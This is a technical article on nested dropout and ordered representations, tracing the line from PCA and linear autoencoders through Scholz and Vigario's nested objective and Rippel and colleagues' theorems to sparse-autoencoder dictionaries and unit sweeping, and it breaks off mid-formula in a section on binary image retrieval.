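# Nested dropout and Matryoshka representation learning as precedents for nested sparse dictionaries

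## Background: why a learned code has no natural order

An ordered representation is a vector whose first few coordinates form a usable summary of the input, with later coordinates adding detail. A user can cut such a vector short and lose as little as possible. Neural networks do not produce ordered vectors by default. Nested dropout (2014), Matryoshka representation learning (2022) and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders (2024) all obtain the order by scoring a model during training on shortened versions of its output.

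The lack of order is easiest to see in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The encoder maps an input vector $x$ of $D$ numbers to a code $z$, a vector of $K$ numbers. The decoder maps the code back to a vector $\hat{x}$ of the original size. Training adjusts both parts to lower the reconstruction loss, usually the squared distance $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ averaged over the data. This loss does not refer to any single coordinate of the code. It is low whenever the decoder can undo what the encoder did, so it leaves much about the code undetermined, including the order of its coordinates.

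### Principal components and the linear autoencoder

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the classical way to get an ordered code. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the previous ones. Each coordinate of the code is the input's position along the corresponding direction. The directions are unique except for their signs if their variances all differ. As *σ-PCA* (2023) points out, PCA cannot separate two components with equal variance, because it distinguishes components only by their variance.

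Now take an autoencoder with no nonlinearity, so that the encoder is a $K \times D$ matrix $B$, the decoder is a $D \times K$ matrix $A$, and $K$ is smaller than $D$. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, worked out the whole loss surface of this network. Its only minimum is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the top $K$ principal components, and every other critical point is a saddle. Training therefore has no bad local minimum to fall into, and in that sense the linear autoencoder does PCA. But the minimum is unique only as a statement about the product $AB$. For any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $C$,

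$$AB = (AC)(C^{-1}B),$$

so the pair $(AC,\ C^{-1}B)$ reconstructs every input exactly as the pair $(A, B)$ does. The network finds the right subspace and an arbitrary coordinate system inside it. Baldi and Hornik expected the $C$ that gradient descent reaches to look more or less random. They thought this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA, and why the hidden units in those simulations seemed to share the work evenly.

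A two-dimensional example is enough to show the problem. Suppose the data have mean zero, variance 9 along the horizontal axis $x_1$, variance 1 along the vertical axis $x_2$, and no correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The plane can stand for the subspace that a two-unit autoencoder has found in a much larger space. Each code below allows perfect reconstruction from both coordinates. The last column gives the average squared error when the decoder receives only the first coordinate, with the second set to zero.

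| Code | Error with both coordinates | Error with the first only |
|---|---|---|
| PCA: $(x_1,\ x_2)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Sheared: $(x_1+x_2,\ x_2)$ | 0 | 2 |
| Rotated by 45°: $\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$ | 0 | 5 |
| Swapped: $(x_2,\ x_1)$ | 0 | 9 |

The middle column gives the ordinary loss, which is the same for all four codes. Each coordinate of the rotated code has a variance of 5, which is the even division that Baldi and Hornik had in mind. A *prefix* is the first $m$ coordinates of a code, with the rest set to zero, and a *prefix loss* is the loss when the decoder may use only that prefix. The last column gives the prefix loss for $m=1$, which differs between the codes.

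Statisticians call an objective *identifiable* when its optimum is unique up to stated symmetries, such as a change of sign. The linear autoencoder identifies only a subspace. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) complained that two runs from different starting points reach different codes of equal quality, which makes experiments hard to compare. Familiar remedies help only partly. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) credit Kunin and colleagues with showing that a uniform penalty on the squared size of the weights narrows the transformations that leave a code equally good from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections. In the table, that would rule out the sheared code but not the rotated and swapped ones.

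In the linear case, the loss of order is a small nuisance. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) gives a simple way to compute the principal directions from the trained weights, and anyone who wants PCA can run it directly. A deep nonlinear decoder has no single weight matrix to decompose, so the order has to come from training.

### The best approximations of different ranks are nested

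A single linear code can be good at every length at once. This follows from a paper on psychological testing, *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (Eckart and Young, 1936). Eckart and Young started with a table of scores, with one row for each test and one column for each person, and looked for the closest table of low rank, meaning one that a few underlying factors could generate. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one components, each multiplied by a non-negative number now called a singular value, with $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. They showed that the best least-squares approximation of rank $b$ keeps the $b$ components with the largest singular values and drops the rest. The remaining squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, $\lambda_{b+1}^2 + \lambda_{b+2}^2 + \dots$, and the solution is unique unless $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_{b+1}$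 are equal. For a data matrix with mean zero, these components are the principal components.

With multipliers 4, 3, 2 and 1, for instance, the best rank-one approximation keeps the first component and has a squared error of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The best rank-two approximation adds the second component, which reduces the error to 5, and the best rank-three approximation adds the third, which reduces it to 1. Each approximation keeps the components of the previous one unchanged.

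Because the optimal linear solutions are nested, a single ordered list of components is optimal at every length, and a loss that sums the prefix losses for several lengths involves no trade-off between them. In most optimisation problems, the solution for one budget is no guide to the solution for the next. The best team of three, for example, need not include the best pair. All the work from nested dropout onwards depends on the linear solutions being nested or, outside the linear case, on the hope that something close to this still holds.

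### Dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions

In dictionary learning, a code can have many more coordinates than its input has dimensions, as long as only a few coordinates are nonzero for any one input. The dictionary is a list of directions, called atoms, and each input is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute, turned to sparse dictionaries because single neurons proved hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, slightly overlapping with others, in the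 space of neuron activations. If so, the directions are the units worth studying, and they outnumber the dimensions of the space. Finding them would let researchers watch for a particular feature while a model runs, or change the model's behaviour by turning the feature up or down.

With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many weighted sums reproduce the same activation vector. Sparsity is what makes the problem solvable at all, since it restricts the search to sums of few atoms. Even so the exact problem is NP-hard, and Bricken and colleagues settled for a cheaper approximation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It writes an activation vector $x$ as

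$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) \ge 0,$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th atom, a column of the decoder matrix, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation that a single-layer encoder computes for it. One such unit, with its activation and its atom, is a *latent*. They had two reasons for the choice. SAEs scale to very large datasets (theirs used 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents), and a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself has no means of reading.

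Early SAEs obtained sparsity with an L1 penalty, a loss term proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that should be large, and it controls the number of active latents only indirectly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) replaced it with the TopK activation function, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0, the average number of latents active on an input, in advance. The OpenAI team used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

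TopK keeps $k$ activations for every input, however much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead, keeping the $nk$ largest activations across $n$ inputs. Suppose $k=2$ and two inputs have activations (5, 4, 3, 0.2) and (1, 0.5, 0.1, 0). TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first input and 1 and 0.5 for the second, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first and only 1 for the second. In the paper's experiments, some inputs had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The marker that opens a text, which has little content, had very few. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of constrained optimisation. TopK has a separate Lagrange multiplier, in effect a separate penalty on activity, for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. After training, a fixed threshold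 replaces the batch rule so that an input's code does not depend on the other inputs in its batch. BatchTopK is still in use, for example in every SAE of *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### The symmetry that sparsity leaves behind

Sparsity removes most of the freedom that a linear autoencoder has. Multiplying a code with two active latents out of 4,096 by a typical rotation makes nearly all its entries non-zero and many of them negative, and the SAE does not allow negative entries. The common constraint that atoms have length one also rules out scaling up a latent while shrinking its atom. However, permuting the latents and their atoms together leaves the reconstruction, the number of active latents and the loss unchanged. A dictionary of 4,096 latents therefore has 4,096! equivalent arrangements, so a latent's position in the list carries no information about it.

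Two training runs can differ by more than the order of their latents, even though reordering is the obvious symmetry of the loss. Bricken and colleagues took two transformers that differed only in their random seeds, trained an SAE on each, and paired every latent in one SAE with the most similar latent in the other. The median correlation between the activations of a pair was 0.72, well above the 0.46 they found for neurons but well below the 1 that identical latents would give. Some of the gap may come from the transformers rather than the SAEs.

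The Eckart–Young nesting does not carry over to sparse dictionaries either, as a small example shows. Suppose the data consist of two equally frequent unit vectors, one 30° above the horizontal and one 30° below, and only one latent can be active at a time. The best single atom is horizontal, with an average squared error of 0.25. The best two atoms are the data vectors themselves, with an error of zero, so the best two-atom dictionary does not contain the best single atom. An ordered dictionary therefore cannot be optimal at both lengths. If the horizontal atom comes first, the error at length two is at least 0.125, and if a data vector comes first, the error at length one rises to 0.375. The weights on the different prefix lengths can therefore affect which atoms are optimal for a sparse dictionary, whereas in PCA the same components are best at every length.

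### Feature splitting and feature absorption

SAE dictionaries of different sizes, trained on the same network, have a relationship that partly resembles the nesting of PCA. Bricken and colleagues found that their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. This is *feature splitting*, in which a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary is divided among several narrower latents in a larger one. They took it as a sign that a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a large one. But they also noticed that features merged as well as split from one size to the next, so the refinement was messier than a tree.

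Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, think splitting need not be a problem, since the narrower latents are still easy to recognise. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, object that splitting leaves the broad concept, which the language model may well use, without its own latent.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. The general latent survives but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, because a more specific latent supplies its direction instead. In an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that appeared to mean "starts with S". It activated on most tokens beginning with that letter but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. The "short" latent's atom pointed in the "starts with S" direction only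 about a fifth as strongly as the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it supplied roughly the same amount of that direction. When they removed this component from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

The sparsity objective causes absorption. Every input with the feature "short" also has the feature "starts with S". Two separate latents would both have to activate on such an input, but one latent whose atom points along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction. If the two directions are at right angles, each feature has strength one and all atoms have length one, then using the single latent reduces the number of active latents from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features.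 When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed one feature so that it occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two features. They then found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and no dictionary size or sparsity level eliminated it.

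## Nested dropout and its proof of equivalence with PCA, 2002 to 2014

Training a network on prefixes of its code predates nested dropout by twelve years. In *Nonlinear PCA*, Scholz and Vigario (2002) wanted a nonlinear version of PCA that kept the components in order. Many nonlinear versions of PCA at the time were autoencoders with extra hidden layers, which let a component follow a curve instead of a straight line. Most of them treated every unit of the code alike, which Scholz and Vigario called symmetric learning, so the units had no order, as in a linear autoencoder.

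A later book chapter by Scholz, Fraunholz and Selbig, in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis*, describes two properties an ordered code should have, scalability and stability. Scalability means that the first $n$ components explain as much variance as any $n$ components could. Stability means that the $i$-th component is the same however many components the network has. PCA has both properties because the best linear approximations of different ranks are nested.

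The chapter also explains why simpler methods do not produce such a code. Sorting the units by variance after training fails even in the linear case. In the earlier example with variances of 9 and 1, both coordinates of the rotated code have a variance of 5, so sorting cannot order them. The sheared code is already in descending order, yet its error at length one is twice the smallest possible. Another method extracts one component, subtracts it from the data and fits the next component to the remainder. This works for linear networks but not for nonlinear ones, where the remaining error means little without the nonlinear mapping that produced it. Requiring the $i$-th unit to have the $i$-th largest variance does not help either, because a network can multiply a coordinate by ten in the encoder and divide it by ten in the decoder, which raises the variance a hundredfold without changing the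 reconstruction.

The reconstruction error does not depend on the scale of the code, so Scholz and Vigario built the order into the error. For a code of two units they minimised

$$E = E_1 + E_{1,2},$$

where $E_1$ is the squared error when the decoder receives only the first unit and $E_{1,2}$ is the error when it receives both. The one-unit network is a part of the two-unit network and shares its weights. At each iteration the algorithm computes both errors and adds their gradients. A weight that belongs only to the second unit does not exist in the smaller network, so its gradient from $E_1$ is zero. The first unit therefore learns from both errors and the second from only one of them. For $k$ units the sum becomes $E_1 + E_{1,2} + \dots + E_{1,\dots,k}$, which is a nested objective with equal weights on all prefix lengths.

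Scholz and Vigario first applied the method to the spectra of stars and to electrical recordings of muscle activity. They reported better classification accuracy, with fewer components, than most traditional approaches.

Scholz and colleagues interpret minimising the sum as a constrained search, in which the best $k$-dimensional description must contain the best description with $k-1$ dimensions. But the sum does not impose that constraint, because training can increase $E_1$ to reduce $E_{1,2}$ if the total goes down. Minimising the sum is equivalent to the constrained search only if a single setting of the weights minimises every term at once. The 2002 method had no proof that such a setting exists, but the 2014 theorems prove that it does for linear networks.

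### Sampling one prefix at a time

The sum also becomes expensive for long codes, because the decoder has to run once for every prefix. With many components, as *σ-PCA* points out, it is cheaper to sample the prefixes at random. Rippel and colleagues introduced the sampling. They started from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units of a network during training, with an independent coin flip for each unit. Dropout treats all units alike and creates no order. Nested dropout acts only on the code, and it always removes units from the end. One training step goes as follows:

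1. Encode an input $x$ as a code $z$ with $K$ units.
2. Draw an index $b$ between 1 and $K$ from a fixed prefix distribution $p$.
3. Set units $b+1, \dots, K$ to zero and keep the first $b$ as they are.
4. Decode the shortened code and measure the squared error.
5. Take a gradient step on the weights of the encoder and decoder.

If $b=2$, for instance, the code (1.2, −0.7, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (1.2, −0.7, 0, 0). Each input in a batch gets its own $b$. Units 1 to $j-1$ are always present when unit $j$ is, so unit $j$ can specialise in what they leave out. Unit 1 has no earlier units to build on and is often the only one kept.

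Let $L_m$ be the prefix loss for length $m$, averaged over the data. The procedure then minimises

$$L = \sum_{m=1}^{K} p(m)\, L_m .$$

A step on one sampled prefix follows the gradient of this sum on average and requires only one reconstruction. With equal probabilities, $L$ is the 2002 objective divided by $K$. Rippel and colleagues chose a geometric distribution, $p(m) = \rho^{m-1}(1-\rho)$ with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which samples short prefixes more often than long ones. This choice leaves the last units with very small gradients, so they introduced a technique called unit sweeping to address the problem.

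### Why the objective creates an order

Rewriting the loss in terms of single units makes the order visible. Let $L_0$ be the error when the decoder receives nothing, and let $g_j = L_{j-1} - L_j$ be the marginal gain from unit $j$, that is, the amount by which the error falls when unit $j$ joins the units before it. Then $L_m = L_0 - g_1 - \dots - g_m$. Unit $j$ contributes its gain only when the sampled index is at least $j$, so

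$$L = L_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{K} P(b \ge j)\, g_j .$$

Each unit's gain is weighted by the probability that the unit survives the cut. Unit 1 always has a weight of 1, and no unit has a larger weight than the one before it. With three units and each cut equally likely, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. A gain of 6 then reduces the loss by 6 if it comes from unit 1, by 4 if it comes from unit 2 and by 2 if it comes from unit 3. Training therefore favors putting the most useful information in the first units.

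Rippel and colleagues expressed this formula in terms of information theory. An autoencoder's negative reconstruction loss corresponds to a lower bound on the mutual information between the input and the code, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The gain $g_j$ then represents the information that unit $j$ adds.

The formula also shows why every prefix length needs a positive probability, a condition called full support. The weights of units $j$ and $j+1$ differ by $p(j)$. If $p(j)=0$, the two weights are equal, and swapping the two units does not change the objective. (The text below the formula in the 2014 paper shifts the index by one and gives the unordered pair as $j-1$ and $j$.) If $p(K)=0$, the last unit has a weight of zero and never receives a gradient. If $p(K)=1$, every weight is 1 and the objective is that of an ordinary autoencoder.

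### The three theorems

Rippel and colleagues proved that nested dropout has a unique optimum, equal to PCA, for an autoencoder with $D$ inputs, a linear encoder and decoder, at most $D$ units, squared error and a prefix distribution with full support. A preference for putting information in the earlier units does not by itself guarantee either result. The proof also assumes zero-mean data, which loses no generality because constant terms in the network can absorb the mean.

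Theorem 1 concerns quality. Every optimum of the nested objective is also an optimum of the ordinary autoencoder with the same number of units.

Theorem 2 restricts the form of the optimum. Let $U$ be the matrix whose columns are the top $K$ principal directions, and let $S$ be the matrix of PCA codes, with one column per input. An ordinary linear autoencoder can reach its optimum with any code $TS$ and decoder $UT^{-1}$, where $T$ is an invertible $K \times K$ matrix. At an optimum of the nested objective, the inverse of the top-left $m \times m$ block of $T$ must also equal the top-left $m \times m$ block of $T^{-1}$ for every $m$. No reordering of the units meets this condition, because every permutation matrix other than the identity has a top-left block with no inverse.

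Theorem 3 adds the constraint that the decoder's columns be orthonormal. The optimum is then unique and is the PCA solution. The decoder's columns are the top $K$ principal directions in descending order of variance, and the code consists of the input's coordinates along them.

The main step in the proof uses the Eckart–Young theorem, which implies that PCA minimises the prefix loss $L_m$ at every length $m$ simultaneously. Call the minimum $L_m^*$. No network can then have a nested loss below $\sum_m p(m) L_m^*$, and PCA attains this value. Any other network that attains it must also have $L_m = L_m^*$ at every length with positive probability, because a loss above the minimum at one length cannot be offset by a loss below the minimum at another. Theorem 1 is the special case $m=K$.

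To find out what each unit learns, subtract successive approximations. Let the matrix $X$ hold the data, with one input per column. Let $a_j$ be the $j$-th column of the decoder and $z_j$ the list of values that unit $j$ takes over the whole dataset. The reconstruction from the first $m$ units is $a_1 z_1^\top + \dots + a_m z_m^\top$. At an optimum it must equal the best rank-$m$ approximation of $X$, which consists of the first $m$ singular components, $\lambda_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \dots + \lambda_m u_m v_m^\top$. The same holds at length $m-1$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

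$$a_m z_m^\top = \lambda_m u_m v_m^\top .$$

The earlier units' contributions cancel, so unit $m$ alone must supply the $m$-th principal component. An outer product determines its two factors up to scale, so the column $a_m$ is $u_m$ divided by some non-zero number $t_m$, and $z_m$ is $\lambda_m v_m$ multiplied by $t_m$.

This conclusion is stronger than Theorem 2 as stated, because it requires $T$ to be diagonal, with diagonal entries $t_m$, whereas the theorem's condition also admits triangular matrices. The sheared code $(x_1+x_2,\ x_2)$ from the earlier example meets that condition but cannot be an optimum, since its error at length one is 2 and PCA's is 1. The theorem is still correct, and its proof contains the stronger result. One equation in the proof makes $T$ lower triangular and another makes it upper triangular, so $T$ must be diagonal.

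Only the scale $t_m$ of each unit remains undetermined. Theorem 3 requires each $a_m$ to have length one, as $u_m$ does, so $t_m$ must be $1$ or $-1$. The proof in the 2014 paper sets every $t_m$ to $1$, but $-1$ works equally well, because flipping both a direction and the sign of its coordinate leaves every reconstruction unchanged. "Unique" in Theorem 3 therefore means unique up to $2^K$ choices of sign, as it does for PCA.

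Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders*, also derived the diagonal form, by studying the equal-weight sum of all the prefix losses. They proved that, without any constraint on the decoder, its columns at the optimum are the principal directions in the right order, each with an arbitrary length. Bao and colleagues identify this summed loss as nested dropout with a uniform distribution and the sampling averaged out.

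Their analysis also covers the rest of the loss surface, which the 2014 theorems do not. Every local minimum of the summed loss is a global minimum. Every critical point of the summed loss is also a critical point of the ordinary loss, but the converse is false. Codes that are optimal for the ordinary loss but have the right components in the wrong order are saddles of the summed loss, so training can still descend from them. They also showed that in the linear case the computation needed for the whole sum does not grow with the number of prefixes, because the sum reduces to a few matrix products. The objection that the sum takes too much computation therefore applies only to nonlinear decoders.

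### Equal variances and missing prefix lengths

The subtraction requires a single best approximation at each length, so the principal components must have different variances. Rippel and colleagues did not state this condition, but Bao and colleagues and Oftadeh and colleagues both do. If the second and third components have equal variance, any direction in the plane they span is an equally good second direction under the nested objective. Oftadeh and colleagues describe how the decoder columns for the tied components then span the right subspace but are not unique within it. PCA has the same ambiguity, so the equivalence still holds.

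Even nearly equal variances can slow the recovery of individual principal directions. In an experiment on 2,000 synthetic data points, Oftadeh and colleagues counted how many decoder columns matched a principal direction in the correct position. With the ordinary loss, none matched at any point in training. With the summed loss, all eventually matched, but the last few took many more iterations than the rest because some of the sample variances were very close together. When two directions have similar variances, rotating them into each other hardly changes the loss, so the gradient that would separate them is small.

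The same subtraction shows what happens when full support fails. Suppose a linear code has 20 units and is trained only at prefix lengths 5 and 20. The first five units must then reconstruct the best rank-five approximation, and units 6 to 20 must together supply the difference between the best approximations of rank 20 and rank five. The first five can be any invertible mixture of the top five principal components, and the other fifteen any invertible mixture of components 6 to 20. The units between one trained prefix length and the next form a *group*. A nested objective with few prefix lengths orders the groups, but the units within each group can mix as freely as in an ordinary linear autoencoder.

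### A worked example with variances 4 and 1

Suppose the data have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances 4 and 1, and the code has two units whose directions are perpendicular and have length one. Apart from signs, the only choice left is the angle of the first direction. Let $b=1$ and $b=2$ be equally likely.

| Direction of unit 1 | Gain from unit 1 | Gain from unit 2 | Prefix loss at length 1 | Prefix loss at length 2 | Nested loss |
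|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the first axis | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| At 45 degrees | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Along the second axis | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The two gains always sum to the total variance of 5, so the prefix loss at length 2 is zero at every angle, and an ordinary autoencoder's loss is the same for every row. The nested loss is lowest in the first row. The telescoped formula gives the same values. With a weight of 1 on the first unit and 0.5 on the second, the first row comes to $5 - 4 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and the last to $5 - 1 - 2 = 2$.

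For variances $\sigma_1^2 > \sigma_2^2$ and an angle $\theta$ between the first direction and the first axis, the nested loss is

$$L(\theta) = p(1)\left[\sigma_2^2 + (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\sin^2\theta\right].$$

The penalty for a wrong angle is the product of $p(1)$, the difference between the variances, and $\sin^2\theta$. It vanishes at every angle if $p(1)$ is zero, which means $p$ lacks full support, or if the variances are equal, in which case PCA cannot determine the directions either. At 90 degrees, where the code is swapped, the slope of the loss is zero, but turning the code in either direction lowers the loss. This is one of the saddles that Oftadeh and colleagues describe.

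### Ordering is free, and the weights do not matter

Two linear autoencoders with the same number of units, one trained with full-support nested dropout and one without, have the same reconstruction error at their optima when the decoder receives every unit. Nested dropout selects an ordered code from a large family of codes that are equally good at full length, and this code is much better at shorter lengths. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Oftadeh and colleagues trained two 100-unit linear autoencoders, one with the summed loss and one with the ordinary loss, and then reconstructed digits from the first ten units alone. The reconstructions from the summed loss were far better because those ten units held the ten largest principal components, whereas the other network had spread the same information over all 100.

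The optimum also does not depend on the prefix distribution, as long as the distribution has full support. In the worked example, lowering $p(1)$ from 0.5 to 0.01 changes the nested losses in the three rows to 0.01, 0.025 and 0.04. The first row still has the lowest loss, but by a much smaller margin, so a poor choice of distribution can slow training without changing the optimum.

In the linear networks covered by the theorems on nested dropout, unit $j$ captures the variance of the $j$-th principal component under any prefix distribution with full support, such as a uniform or geometric one. The choice of distribution therefore does not affect how much information each unit holds, although Rippel and colleagues described it as a way to decide this in advance and took the telescoped formula to show how the choice governs the allocation. The distribution can influence the allocation only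 in networks where no single code is best at every length, and the theorems do not cover those.

One proposed application of nested dropout is broadcasting, where a sender transmits one ordered code and each receiver gets only as many units as its connection allows. If $p$ is the distribution of connection speeds, the nested objective is the average error over all receivers. A sender with a linear code does not need to know $p$, because PCA is best for every receiver. With a nonlinear code, improving the picture for slow connections may make it worse for fast ones, so the sender has to know $p$.

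The small sparse dictionary described earlier, with data vectors 30° above and below the horizontal and one active latent per input, behaves in this second way. Let $w$ be the weight on the one-atom prefix and $1-w$ the weight on the full two-atom dictionary, and let each prefix use whichever of its atoms fits best. The best second atom then coincides with one of the data vectors, and the best first atom lies at an angle $\varphi$ from the horizontal, on the side of the other, where

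$$\tan 2\varphi = \sqrt3\,\frac{1-w}{1+w}.$$

With $w=0.1$, the first atom lies about 27° from the horizontal, close to a data vector. With equal weights it lies at 15°, and with $w=0.9$ at about 3°. Every choice of weights gives a different dictionary, and the equal-weight solution is not optimal at either length, so sparsity alone removes both advantages of the linear case.

### The scope of the proof

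The theorems cover linear decoders, linear or sigmoidal encoders, and codes with no more units than the input has dimensions. A sigmoidal encoder passes each unit's value through an S-shaped function. Rippel and colleagues said that their proofs extend to this case but did not include the extension. The extension is plausible for the first two theorems if the function passes through the origin, because it is nearly straight there. An encoder with very small weights and a decoder with correspondingly large ones can then approximate a linear network as closely as desired. Theorem 3, however, requires the decoder's columns to have length one, which rules out the large weights. An S-shaped function with a limited range cannot in general produce the PCA code under that constraint, so the sigmoidal version of Theorem 3 would need a different constraint or its own proof.

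A nonlinearity in the code layer adds little. Scholz and colleagues cite a result of Bourlard and Kamp that an autoencoder with no other hidden layers can only perform linear PCA, even if its code units are nonlinear. To go beyond PCA, a network needs nonlinear hidden layers both before and after the code, and the proof doesn't cover networks with those layers. The equivalence therefore holds only where PCA could already supply the ordered code. It is still useful as a check, because it shows that the nested objective finds the right ordered code exactly in the one setting where that code is known.

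Oftadeh and colleagues note that their results still apply to a stack of linear layers, since it multiplies out to a single matrix. They also let the network predict a target other than its own input. The ordered directions are then those that best explain the part of the target that a linear function of the input can predict. A nested objective for a linear predictor thus has the same guarantee as one for a linear autoencoder, provided the relevant variances differ.

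With nonlinear layers, the argument fails at its first step, because no counterpart of the Eckart–Young theorem ensures that one network can minimise every prefix loss at once. The number of units is also no longer a good measure of how much a code can hold. A sufficiently flexible decoder can run a single curve through every point of a finite training set, so one unit is enough to reconstruct all of it. Rippel and colleagues nevertheless made the general claim that truncated codes from their method contain as much information as possible. Training a deep network is not guaranteed to achieve this, and only experiments can show how close it comes.

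The limit on the number of units matters most for sparse dictionaries. If a linear code has more units than the data's $D$ dimensions, the first $D$ units already reconstruct every input perfectly. Adding later units doesn't change the reconstruction, so each of them must have either an activation that is always zero or a decoder column of zeros. Sparse autoencoders, however, typically have many times $D$ units. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) restate the 2014 theorem with this limit, then use a different kind of uniqueness result for larger dictionaries.

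## Training ordered codes in practice, 2014 to 2021

The PCA theorems show which linear code minimises the nested objective, but not how long a network takes to reach it. With the geometric distribution that Rippel and colleagues chose, the last units of a long code learn so slowly that in practice they may never finish training.

### Why late units starve

Unit $j$ receives a gradient only when the sampled index is at least $j$, which under a geometric distribution happens with probability $\rho^{\,j-1}$. At $\rho=0.9$, unit 51 receives a gradient on about 0.5% of inputs, and unit 100 on about 0.003%, or one in 34,000. A full pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, would therefore train unit 100 once or twice on average.

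A larger $\rho$ only moves the problem to later units in the code. Rippel and colleagues trained a deep network with 512 code units and $\rho=0.97$, making two passes through 79 million images. Without a remedy, the last unit would have taken part in about 28 of the 159 million reconstructions.

Their main remedy was *unit sweeping*, which researchers later reused in sparse autoencoders. It works because late units hardly affect early ones. When unit $i$ is present, a later unit $j$ is present with probability $\rho^{\,j-i}$, so at $\rho=0.9$ a unit 50 places later is present only 0.5% of the time. The early unit can therefore converge while the late ones are still changing. Once it does, the algorithm freezes its weights, stops computing their gradients and moves on to the next unit. The geometric distribution suits this procedure because it is memoryless. If the sampled index is past the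 frozen units, the number of further units kept has the same distribution as at the start. Training can therefore sample only those indices and treat the next unit as it first treated unit 1.

Freezing also makes the training greedy. This does not hurt a linear network, since the best first $m$ directions do not depend on later ones. In a nonlinear network, a frozen unit cannot adjust to units that learn later, even if a different early unit would have worked better with them. The evidence for sweeping is visual. Rippel and colleagues trained a 100-unit autoencoder on CIFAR-10 with and without it and printed the filters, the pixel patterns to which the units respond, which became finer as the index increased.

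Starvation also disrupts regularisation, the use of penalties to keep a network's weights small. The gradient of the reconstruction error shrinks as a unit's index grows, while an ordinary penalty applies equally to every unit. Suppose $\rho=0.9$ and the penalty's gradient is 1% as large as the reconstruction gradient on unit 1. On unit 51, if the two units are otherwise alike, the penalty's gradient is about twice as large as the reconstruction gradient and drives the weights towards zero. Rippel and colleagues therefore gave each unit its own penalty coefficient. They fixed the ratio between the two gradients in advance, and the algorithm adjusted the coefficients during training to maintain it.

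### Binary codes for image retrieval

Rippel and colleagues applied their deep network to image retrieval, which means finding the pictures in a database that most resemble a query. The network had layers of 3,072, 2,048, 1,024, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,072 units, and the middle layer was the code. They trained it on 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79,302,017 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. They then thresholded each code unit to produce a bit, so that every bit had the same fixed proportion of ones.

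A binary code whose bits run from most to least important can be used to arrange a database as a tree. The first bit splits the database into two branches, the second splits each branch again, and so on. The program encodes a query and follows the code's bits down the tree until fewer than $R$ images share the whole path. It then steps back one level and returns the images there. Similarity depends on how many leading bits two codes share, so two nearly identical images on either side of the first threshold end up in different halves of the tree. A penalty on changes in the code under small random noise makes such splits less likely, and adding this penalty improved retrieval.

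A query took about 200 microseconds on average in a database of a million entries with 2,048-bit codes. Rippel and colleagues reported that this was 15,000 times faster than either a linear scan or semantic hashing, an earlier method that looks up every code within a given number of bit flips of the query. For 2,048 bits and two flips, semantic hashing needs about 2.1 million lookups, which is more than the number of entries in the database.

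These figures measure speed only. The trained code that they describe has 512 bits, not 2,048, and their evidence for the quality of retrieval consists of example images. The tree also makes less use of a long code than the headline figure suggests. They estimate that a search reads about

$$\frac{\log_2(N/R)}{H(\beta)}$$

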